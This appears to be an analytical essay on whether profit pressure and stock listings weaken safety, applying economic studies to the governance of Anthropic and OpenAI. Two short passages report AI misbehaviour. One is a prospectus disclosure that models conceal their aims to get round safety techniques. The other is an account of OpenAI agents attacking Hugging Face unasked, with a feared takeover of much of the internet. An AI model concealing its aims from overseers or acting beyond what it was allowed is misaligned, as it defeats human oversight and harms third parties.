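Nuclear power shows that a profit motive can improve safety. After some American states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept, and found that safety improved after the sales, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect it to save money. The reactors also generated more electricity.

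Hausman explained in a shorter account of the study that plant managers in a competitive market gain by avoiding safety incidents. Suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day from selling electricity. If a fault shuts it down for 30 days, the owner loses $30 million, so spending $5 million to prevent the fault makes financial sense. A utility whose prices depend on its costs may be able to recover some of the loss from its customers, which gives it less reason to spend the $5 million.

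She was more cautious in her shorter account than in the paper, concluding only that safety hadn't worsened and might have improved. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to compare, so her results can't show whether the new owners changed the risk of one. The reactors also changed owners and lost price regulation at about the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

An AI model, by contrast, can keep earning money while criminals misuse it. An AI developer would have the same incentive as a reactor owner only if something forced it to take a dangerous model offline, or if customers left quickly.

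### When money runs short

Self-funded firms have no analysts' forecasts to meet, but they can run out of money. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rose with debt and after companies lost cash, and fell when companies gained cash. An earlier draft reported that changes in cash mattered most at companies with a lot of debt. Wardlaw explained in *The Safety Mag* that companies with cash problems often pay their lenders instead of spending on things whose value is harder to measure or comes later.

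They also found that companies lost value as injuries rose. Cohn and colleagues later used those estimates to calculate that the fall in injuries after private equity buyouts would go with a 1.2% to 1.6% rise in a company's value. So firms short of cash may be cutting safety work that would have paid for itself. But injuries might just be a sign of poor management, which lowers a company's value in many other ways.

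Other sources of financial strain have similar effects. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines companies that broke the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more power over them. The lenders pressed for lower costs, and workplaces became less safe. Liu, Lu and colleagues found that large increases in the minimum wage raised injury rates by 4.6% on average, and by more at firms more likely to be short of money.

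Cohn and Wardlaw studied only listed companies, so they couldn't test whether private firms suffer more. Small private firms that can't sell shares probably do, because they have fewer ways to replace lost cash. The finding is therefore a reason to worry about poorly funded developers, not well-funded private ones such as OpenAI.

Rich companies can also cut safety spending as if they were short of money. In 2005, an explosion at a Texas City refinery owned by BP, a large listed oil company, killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. According to Cohn and colleagues, managers had cut funding to replace a pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years. Investigators blamed intense pressure to cut costs and concluded that the valve's failure had contributed to the accident.

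More money doesn't always mean more safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that higher metal prices led to substantially more injuries and more breaches of safety rules in American metal mines. When a change gave a mine more cash without making its output more valuable, injuries fell. A boom brings in cash, but it also increases the revenue a mine gives up for each hour it spends on safety, and the second effect was stronger.

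Larch would face the same problem in a boom. Suppose two weeks of extra testing would prevent $10 million in later losses. If a new model normally earns Larch $2 million a week, the delay costs $4 million and is worth it. If a boom raises those earnings to $20 million a week, the delay costs $40 million, which is more than it saves. An extra $100 million from investors would make either delay easier to afford but wouldn't change its cost.

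This finding may be the most useful one for the AI industry, where revenue has been growing very fast. It suggests that developers could skip tests even when they have plenty of cash, and that a self-funded firm with a popular product would be as tempted to do so as a listed one.

### Putting safety records in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mining companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in them. Companies had to list violations, orders from inspectors, legal actions and deaths, according to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011). The records were already public elsewhere, so the law changed only where they appeared.

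Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners didn't. Relative to the second group, citations for breaking safety rules fell by 11% in the first group and injuries fell by 13%. Productivity fell too, so the companies seem to have given up some output for safety.

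Investors who would never have searched a mining regulator's records may have noticed the same information in a financial report, and managers may have expected investors to notice. This fits the earlier example of Larch, where a manager chose to wait once shareholders could verify the benefit. But an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 people in the same year as the law, which may have put extra pressure on companies, especially large ones.

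Mines respond to disasters at other mines in the same state. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* reports that in the second year after a disaster, these mines had accident rates 18% to 80% lower and productivity 11% lower. The lost output was worth about two and a half times as much as the safety gains, using standard estimates of the value of a life and the cost of an injury. By that measure, mines can be too careful, although the calculation depends heavily on the value given to a life.

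Disclosure worked in mining partly because the records were easy to compare. Government inspectors applied the same rules to every mine, so an investor could see when one company had twice as many citations as another. The long risk section in Anthropic's prospectus has no comparable figure, and investors can't compare developers' safety unless someone measures it the same way at each one.

### The results side by side

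| Effect on safety | Study | Comparison | Result | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Gilje and Wittry | Coal mines before and after a listed owner took over | 57% more low-probability violations, more deaths | Managers under pressure that owners can't judge |
| Worse | Caskey and Ozel | Listed firms that just met forecasts and other listed firms | 5–15% more injuries | Profit targets |
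| Worse | Shive and Forster | Listed and independent private firms | Private firms emitted about a third less | Less involved owners |
| Worse | Gupta and colleagues | Nursing homes with and without private equity owners | 11% higher risk of death | Cuts to care that patients can't easily judge |
| Worse | Cohn and Wardlaw | Companies that lost cash or had more debt | More injuries | Shortage of cash |
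| Worse | Charles and colleagues | Metal mines when prices rose | More injuries and rule-breaking | Time spent on safety costs more in a boom |
| Better | Liang and colleagues | Listed and private workplaces | About one fewer injury per 100 employees | Attention from media and regulators |
| Better | Cohn and colleagues | Listed companies after private equity buyouts | 11–15% fewer injuries | Closer monitoring, perhaps less short-term pressure |
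| Better | Hausman | Reactors that regulated utilities sold | Improved safety measures | Owners lose income when a reactor stops |
| Better | Christensen and colleagues | Mines with safety records in financial reports | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries | Disclosure to investors |

### Harms that are rare or fall on strangers

Economists could study mines because mine accidents are common enough to count. There are only a handful of leading AI developers. Suppose each of seven developers has a 2% chance of a catastrophic accident every year. The chance that none of them has one in five years is about 49%. If going public doubled the risk at all seven, that chance would still be about 24%. Five years without a catastrophic accident would be very weak evidence on whether listing had made the industry more dangerous.

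Researchers can partly get around this by counting warning signs, as Gilje and Wittry did with violations that hadn't yet hurt anyone. For AI developers, these might include planned tests that were skipped, or dangerous behaviour found only after release. But inspectors visit mines every few months and grade what they find. If AI developers count their own warning signs, the most careful developer may look the worst because it searches hardest.

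Injured workers can join a union, claim compensation or leave, and Caskey and Ozel's results suggest that unions and compensation costs limit the damage from profit targets. Strangers harmed by an AI model have no such leverage, so the studies of pollution and nursing homes are probably better guides to AI harms of this kind than the studies of factory injuries.

Private owners' concern for the people around them may not help much either. That concern seems to have protected miners who worked near the owner's headquarters, but the victims of an AI accident could be anywhere, and the founder of a self-funded developer is unlikely to know them. A founder may still care about strangers on principle, but none of these studies tested that.

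Harm that outsiders can't observe is a further problem. *Production and externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives the example of drug companies that marketed opioids aggressively, at a cost to society far beyond any legal penalty. According to Altiorem's *Production and externalities*, owners who find it expensive to monitor managers tend to rely on pay for performance, which can encourage managers to produce more of whatever does the harm.

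For example, Larch's owners might promise the chief executive 1% of sales because they can't follow her daily decisions. If she releases a model a month early and sells an extra $1 billion, she earns another $10 million, even if criminals use the model to defraud people. A founder who owns and runs the whole company keeps all the profit from an early release, so she has a stronger incentive to release early than a hired chief executive does, unless she cares about the victims.

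The findings on scrutiny might apply better to AI companies, though that scrutiny may not depend on a listing. Liang and colleagues found that reporters and regulators paid more attention to listed firms, but journalists already cover OpenAI closely while it is private. Going public would probably add less scrutiny there than at an ordinary manufacturer. A small, little-known self-funded developer could escape attention for much longer, even if its model were just as dangerous.

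## What company charters and filings allow

Outside scrutiny can do little unless someone inside the company has the power to act on it. A company's charter, contracts and internal policies determine who can refuse to release a profitable but risky model. Many of these documents become public only when a company prepares to list. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, can elect a majority of the company's directors. In early October 2026, the pseudonymous blogger loops was still urging Anthropic to publish the agreement behind the trust (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Anthropic filed it with its prospectus less than three weeks later.

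### What the law permits

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and OpenAI turned its business into one in October 2025. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

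The law doesn't specify how directors of a public benefit corporation should weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of other people the company affects. Suppose three more months of testing an AI model would cost shareholders $1 billion but prevent $20 billion of damage to other people. The directors could delay the release, or they could release the model on time and argue that the extra income will pay for safety research. Courts would probably uphold either decision, because under the "business judgment rule" judges don't second-guess decisions that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest.

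The same rule protects ordinary boards that consider outsiders' interests, so some scholars think the public benefit corporation is almost redundant, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. The form matters more when someone offers to buy the company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). In Gadinis's view, Elon Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors could weigh that objection against the price. For an AI developer, the wrong owner might be a competitor that planned to skip safety tests.

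Only shareholders can sue the directors for striking the wrong balance, and Delaware law normally requires them to hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's market value was about $1 trillion in late November, so a 2% stake would have cost $20 billion. Listing therefore made many more investors eligible to sue. But judges defer to directors, and investors seem more likely to sue over lost profit than over neglected safety.

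Listed public benefit corporations offer little precedent. They include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, which are much smaller than Anthropic, and their directors have rarely had to defend such choices in court. Sarah Kreps, who runs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

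Anthropic divides money and votes among five classes of shares. Its prospectus and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, give the main terms:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | None |
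| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic's trust fills four of the seven board seats, and the founders can decide who gets the other three (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Public shareholders therefore can't elect any director the founders oppose.

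The trust's majority has been less secure in practice. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted. One of them resigned in May. According to loops, the trust had not replaced him by early October, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that one of the trust's seats also needs further approval, so the trustees may not be able to fill it alone.

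In late October, the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others were the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thought this looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees choose their own successors, but the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was a gamble on the trustees' character.

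The founders' control doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. If they give away 80% of that, as they have promised, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Issuing more shares to the public won't reduce their share of the vote either. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote.

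If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. A 60–40 split in Class A then becomes a 60–40 result overall, so outside investors could decide the vote. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained members of their holding company for 90 days. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

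Recipients of donated shares don't always control the votes. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, two charities have permanently given the votes on their Anthropic shares to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company into a fund for public benefit, as non-voting Class N shares.

Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to oversee the choice of board candidates. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, explained that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its board. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that deals with nominations, which gives more influence over the board to a founder who is also the company's president and the chief executive's sister.

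### How the trust could lose its power

Published accounts differ on who can remove or overrule the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. loops found nothing in the early-October charter that let shareholders override it. That charter required the trust's consent to convert its share into an ordinary one, so loops guessed that the separate trust agreement contained a way to dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz, who read the October prospectus, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

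The accounts differ partly because Anthropic has changed its rules. One earlier version, quoted in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, required either 85% of the general vote, not counting the trust's, or a combination of founders and large majorities of preferred shareholders. Venture funds usually buy preferred shares, which carry special rights. None of the five share classes that Anthropic set out for its listing is preferred, so *Fortune*'s account fits the company before it listed. Mowshowitz's account describes the listed company better, and it would help explain why Anthropic created Class E, whose holders vote on little else. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) described those votes as covering "specified protections".

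In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), lawyers who designed the trust called it "a kind of modest experiment" and defended letting a supermajority of shareholders override it. They saw this power as a safeguard for shareholders against trustees who acted badly. The required majority was to grow over time, because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

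An override that needs employees as well as founders has some advantages over one that investors control. A venture fund that wants faster growth can't buy enough shares to end the trust, and the founders can't end it without their employees' support. But employees own shares too, worth an estimated $232 billion at the listing. If the trustees replaced the chief executive to stop a release and the share price fell by 30%, employees would lose about $70 billion on paper just as the founders were asking them to vote against the trustees.

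Employees who believe in the company's mission might still refuse, and Anthropic tries to hire people who would. But those who leave over a safety dispute have less influence. An employee who joins a competitor loses their Class E shares, according to Rijo, and many AI researchers would look for their next job at a competitor.

Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share ceasing to exist or passing to another holder. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, KSL reported. They would then return to the flexible legal duty to balance interests, and nobody outside the company's management would have a special right to replace them.

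The trustees could also keep their power but fail to use it. According to Sharma, the trust agreement lets outside shareholders enforce its terms only if they hold at least 10% of certain votes continuously for a year and stay above that level throughout the lawsuit. Votes from the founders' special share and from any shares that trustees own don't count toward the total. If the votes that do count came from shares worth half of Anthropic's late-November value, a group would need shares worth about $50 billion. Investors who first bought at the listing can't qualify before November 2027.

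The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can enforce the agreement without meeting that threshold, but their own conduct might be in question. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company but would be unlikely to sue them for permitting an unsafe and profitable plan. The 10% rule makes such a suit harder, but even without it, few investors would have a financial reason to sue.

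### Who can stop a release

Anthropic decides whether to release a model mainly under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for assessing dangerous models and deciding what precautions they need. Shareholders don't vote on releases, and the trustees don't usually decide them either. In its prospectus, Anthropic expressly denied the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI.

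Under that policy, Sharma reported, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

That exception covers an argument that a company in a race will find tempting, which is that a dangerous model would soon exist anyway. If every developer reasons this way, all of them may release one. Trustees without shares must approve the argument, which is a real check, but managers may be able to avoid it by justifying a release on other grounds, such as the strength of their precautions.

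Trustees who oppose an ordinary release can advise the directors or replace them. New directors could then order the chief executive to stop the release, or dismiss him. This might work against a plan carried out over a year, but it would probably take too long if the model is due within days. Before the listing, the trust had a right to advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops. The examples loops gave don't include an ordinary release to customers.

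The board's safety and risk committee is charged with helping oversee the safety and security of models. In October, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on a release. The board could presumably delay a release by instructing the chief executive to do so, but directors would first have to learn of a problem and agree to act.

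Sharma proposed that boards ask their finance chiefs to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic's bill from SpaceX alone would be $3.75 billion over three months. If the company hasn't set money aside for that, the formal right to wait may be of little use. He also wanted companies to record who was responsible for any override of a pause, and the reasons for it, before the release, because a board that learns of an override afterwards can punish those responsible but can no longer stop the release.

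### What Anthropic told investors about the cost of safety

Anthropic told investors that its risk assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. It didn't estimate how much revenue this might cost, so investors can't tell whether the company expects to lose $100 million or $10 billion.

Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled Anthropic a national security risk. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warned that other customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The refusal fits the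 definition of a safety choice because the company stood to lose sales by it.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company share that concern. It also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Investors who read this would know that insurance might not protect their money. But a company can't lose more than it owns, which is the problem Shavell described, so the warning gives them no reason to care about damage beyond the company's value.

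Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing what they are trying to do, and that it may become less able to measure their behaviour. This disclosure could help a manager who later delays a model because the tests are no longer reliable, since shareholders can't easily complain that they weren't warned. But companies also write risk factors to defend themselves in court, and Anthropic would get the same legal protection if it released the model and the warning came true.

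The company changed one warning shortly before the listing. In an amendment on 2 November, it told investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold its own policy sets for dramatically faster progress due to AI, Rijo reported. On 10 November, it said that it had reached that threshold. Because the company had to keep its prospectus up to date, the public got a dated statement about a safety threshold, which a private company could have kept to itself.

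Investors also learned that excessive caution might cost them money. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down more broadly only if the whole industry did. Gan's model of three competing developers supports that position, because most of the benefit of slowing down disappears when only one developer does it. Anthropic's position also gave buyers of the shares little reason to expect a long pause by the company alone.

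### A foundation at OpenAI and founders elsewhere

OpenAI gives an outside body more formal power than Anthropic. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, while Anthropic's trust controls four of seven seats. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Both powers appear in a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, according to Stokel-Walker, so OpenAI can't drop them by rewriting an internal policy.

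At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates normally decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can stop a release he has approved. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable general veto.

The foundation has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. It owns 26% of OpenAI, which would be worth about $325 billion at the company's November valuation. Its directors can't keep that money, but they can spend it on charity, and a long delay might leave them with less. Many of the directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

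OpenAI has tried to separate the roles of foundation director and company director. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. These appointments reduce the conflict of interest for both men, but most decisions need the support of other directors too.

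The planned listing could give OpenAI a reason to seek changes to the agreement. A critic quoted in Fortune in June expected that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if investors wouldn't pay a reasonable price for shares with such strong non-profit control. OpenAI might get a higher price by weakening the foundation before it lists, so comparing its conduct before and after the listing could miss the most important change.

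Control of SpaceX rests with its founder, Elon Musk, rather than with a foundation or independent trustees. A founder with that much power can order a costly delay without persuading other shareholders, but if he refuses, nobody with a formal duty to the public can order one. Public benefit status and founder control are therefore separate protections. Anthropic has both, while Meta's founder has kept control but the company lacks public benefit status.

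Founder control has also become common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg took from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with unequal voting rights have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This doesn't prove that founder control helps, because successful founders may be better placed to insist on it. But investors evidently don't always punish companies for limiting their voting power, which makes it easier for an AI developer to list without giving investors power over safety.

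Outside shareholders can still propose resolutions, and some at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta have used them to raise concerns about AI. At Meta, none can pass if Zuckerberg votes against it. The overall result can also hide how much support a proposal has among other shareholders. If a founder with 60% of the votes opposes a resolution and it gets 20% of the total, half of the votes outside his control were in favour. The board can see from such a result that many of its other investors are worried, even though reporters may call it a heavy defeat.

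At Anthropic, the founders could defeat a safety resolution by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A shareholder supported it. They could defeat a resolution to speed up releases by the same margin.

### Pressure from employees and suppliers

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how a listed company can abandon its good intentions, a process they called "amoral drift". Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder offers $110, planning to end the company's costly safety work. An investor with 1,000 shares dislikes the plan but would gain $10,000 by selling. Her decision is very unlikely to determine whether the bid succeeds, so she doesn't feel responsible for the outcome, and she sells.

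If most shareholders reason that way, the bidder wins. Directors who want to keep their jobs may therefore cut the safety work before anyone makes an offer. Hart and Zingales thought this could happen even without a credible bidder, because many directors believe the law requires them to maximise share value.

Suggested defences include unequal voting rights, commitments in the charter and a board like a charitable foundation's. Anthropic has a version of each. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still have less than half of the general vote and no power over the trust's seats.

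*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that such defences guard against the wrong people. At an AI company, employees and suppliers of computing often own large stakes, so they want growth as much as any investor does. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also bring the company to a halt, employees by leaving and suppliers by cutting off its computing power. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders".

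Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when a non-profit board that didn't answer to shareholders controlled the company. The board dismissed Altman. Employees threatened to resign, Microsoft promised them all jobs, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Many employees had hoped to sell shares in a tender offer, which looked doubtful after the dismissal. A few months later, they could sell at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

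The episode is good evidence of who had power at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that they used it against safety. Stokel-Walker reported that an independent review later found the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. Employees may also have supported Altman out of loyalty or because they thought the board had explained itself badly. The chapter presents its account of their motives as speculation.

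OpenAI was private at the time, so a company can face this kind of pressure without being listed. A listing may ease the pressure, because staff can sell their shares on an exchange without needing the company to arrange a tender offer. However, they then have a daily share price to worry about.

Anthropic's contracts suggest that suppliers could have similar influence over it. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. If a six-month delay caused Anthropic to miss a target, it could lose part of that money as well as sales, even though Google's Class N shares carry no general vote. Anthropic redacted the targets in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell how long a delay would cause it to miss one.

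Anthropic's rules for overriding the trust make the chapter's argument more pressing. The chapter dealt mostly with informal power, such as threats to resign, and appeared before Anthropic planned to give employees special voting shares. Employees can now also join the founders in a formal vote against the trustees. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), Frazier and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. If founders and staff can undo a commitment together, it will last only as long as enough of them support it.

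Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to keep the company's governance in line with its mission. In its prospectus, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and defended its plans for the trust's share as preserving flexibility if circumstances change. Flexibility is a reasonable aim for a young company whose trustees could make serious mistakes, but it would also be useful to founders who had changed their minds about safety.

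The *Harvard Law Review* chapter proposes changing what employees gain from growth. A company could give staff more shares after three years if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. Someone would have to measure safety fairly, and the chapter suggests an outside body like the trust. Three years may also be too short, since a researcher could collect the shares long before the danger from her work appeared.

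Another proposal is a bond that a company must repay only if it fails to meet its social goals. Larch could raise $500 million this way and pay its engineers in cash instead of shares. If it later abandoned its safety commitments, its shareholders would bear the cost of repaying the money. Lenders willing to accept such terms are hard to find. Private start-ups depend on wealthy individuals and institutions, few of whom would agree, but a listed developer could at least offer the bonds to the public.

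## Anthropic before and after its stock market listing

Anthropic's charter and policies leave most decisions about training and releasing models to its managers, so their actions are better evidence than what the documents allow. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, but comparing its conduct before and after that date is difficult because the listing may have influenced managers earlier. In Stein's model, managers care about the share price as soon as they expect to sell shares, and Anthropic had been preparing to sell shares for months.

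### The promise Anthropic dropped in February

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and made that promise conditional. Anthropic now expects to hold back mainly if it leads the field and sees a serious risk of catastrophe. The new version also separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends for the industry, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

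Anthropic argued that if it alone stopped, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development. It also thought the science of measuring AI risks was less settled than it had hoped in 2023, and that governments had done too little to hold every developer to the same rules. Critics replied that a promise to stop matters most when competitors keep going, and that Anthropic had dropped it just as keeping it might have started to require sacrifices.

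Public shareholders can't have demanded the change, because Anthropic had none for another nine months. Private investors might have welcomed it, because a firm promise to stop training could have made their shares worth less. But Anthropic's stated reason, competition, would apply equally to a developer with no investors. Outsiders can't tell from the revision itself which explanation is right.

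### Filing to list while calling for a slowdown

In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private round that valued it at $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus. A company that can raise $65 billion privately doesn't need a stock exchange to find investors. The private investors also had much the same reason to want growth as anyone who bought at the listing, since they had already paid a price that valued the company at nearly $1 trillion.

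In June, an investor may also have affected what Anthropic could do. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off a government crackdown on Anthropic. Amazon is a major shareholder in Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power, so it's hard to say which interest mattered, if either did. More government pressure is the opposite of what people usually fear from investors.

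The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September over safety concerns. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, reported that his departure started a wider debate about AI safety. On the day of the listing, Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

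Coxon left about ten weeks before Anthropic had public shareholders, so they can't have caused his complaint, but the planned listing could have contributed to it. Some of the researchers who broke with Anthropic in 2026 accused it of pushing the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement, which is also the core of the business plan that Anthropic presented to investors in October. However, Anthropic's founders believed in building powerful AI long before they planned to list, and they might have pursued this research with any kind of funding.

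In the same month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down, and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably since the summer, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

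The only step Amodei committed Anthropic to take on its own was giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Limiting the speed of progress would require companies to agree and governments to help. He thought a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. An investor in Anthropic would have had little to object to, because the evaluators didn't slow the company down and any wider limits would have slowed its competitors too.

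### What the listing raised and who could sell

Investors wanted more shares than Anthropic first offered. On 10 November, it proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, EconoTimes reported. It ended up selling 980 million at $83, which raised the record $81.3 billion. Anthropic said in the same filing that it had reached its threshold for AI-driven progress, but this evidently didn't deter buyers.

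The banks running the sale then bought another 147 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At the offer price, these bring the sale's total to about $93.5 billion. With the separate $26 billion private sale and the $131 billion it already had, Anthropic could hold as much as $250 billion before fees, compared with about $238 billion based on the headline figure alone.

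The Associated Press article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) put the company's market value at $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. That figure probably includes options and notes that could later become shares, because the roughly 13.4 billion shares outstanding were worth only $1.42 trillion even at November's highest closing price. At the offer price, they were worth $1.1 trillion, about 15% more than the valuation private investors had accepted in May.

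Each of the seven founders held shares worth more than $20 billion, but none of them could sell on the first day. Other directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees could together sell up to 315 million shares. The limit was a tenth of the group's locked-up holdings, which came to about $26 billion at the offer price. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but the figures don't show how many came from staff.

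The listing terms made it easier for employees to leave over a safety decision, because those who had resigned could sell the shares they already owned on the same day as those who stayed. The next selling date was 15 December, when up to 303 million more shares could come onto the market. Later dates were 5 January, 19 January and 2 February.

### Whether investors forced Anthropic to grow

Investors don't appear able to force Anthropic to release a model by withholding money. Mowshowitz noted that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion and its operating loss was small by comparison. At that rate of loss, its pre-listing cash would have lasted more than fifty years. A product-first firm with ordinary savings couldn't have funded nearly as long a delay.

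Anthropic's computing commitments make it look less free. It has promised suppliers $895.4 billion, which is more than thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Unless the payments are spread over a very long time, the company can make them only if its sales grow greatly. This need for growth may be the strongest pressure the company faces, and it predates the listing.

Investors' expectations were also high before the listing. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, which would be extraordinary at almost any other company. Mowshowitz called it "not good growth" and thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI that quarter, partly because people disliked several of Anthropic's models. The company's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. Investors' disappointment with this growth fits Christensen's description of money that is impatient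 for growth.

But impatient investors can't necessarily make managers hurry. Anthropic had enough cash to ignore a lower share price for some time, and the founders had enough votes to stop shareholders from replacing them. The remaining pressure came from the commitments, employees' wealth and the founders' wish to stay among the leading developers. A self-funded company with the same ambitions would have that last motive too.

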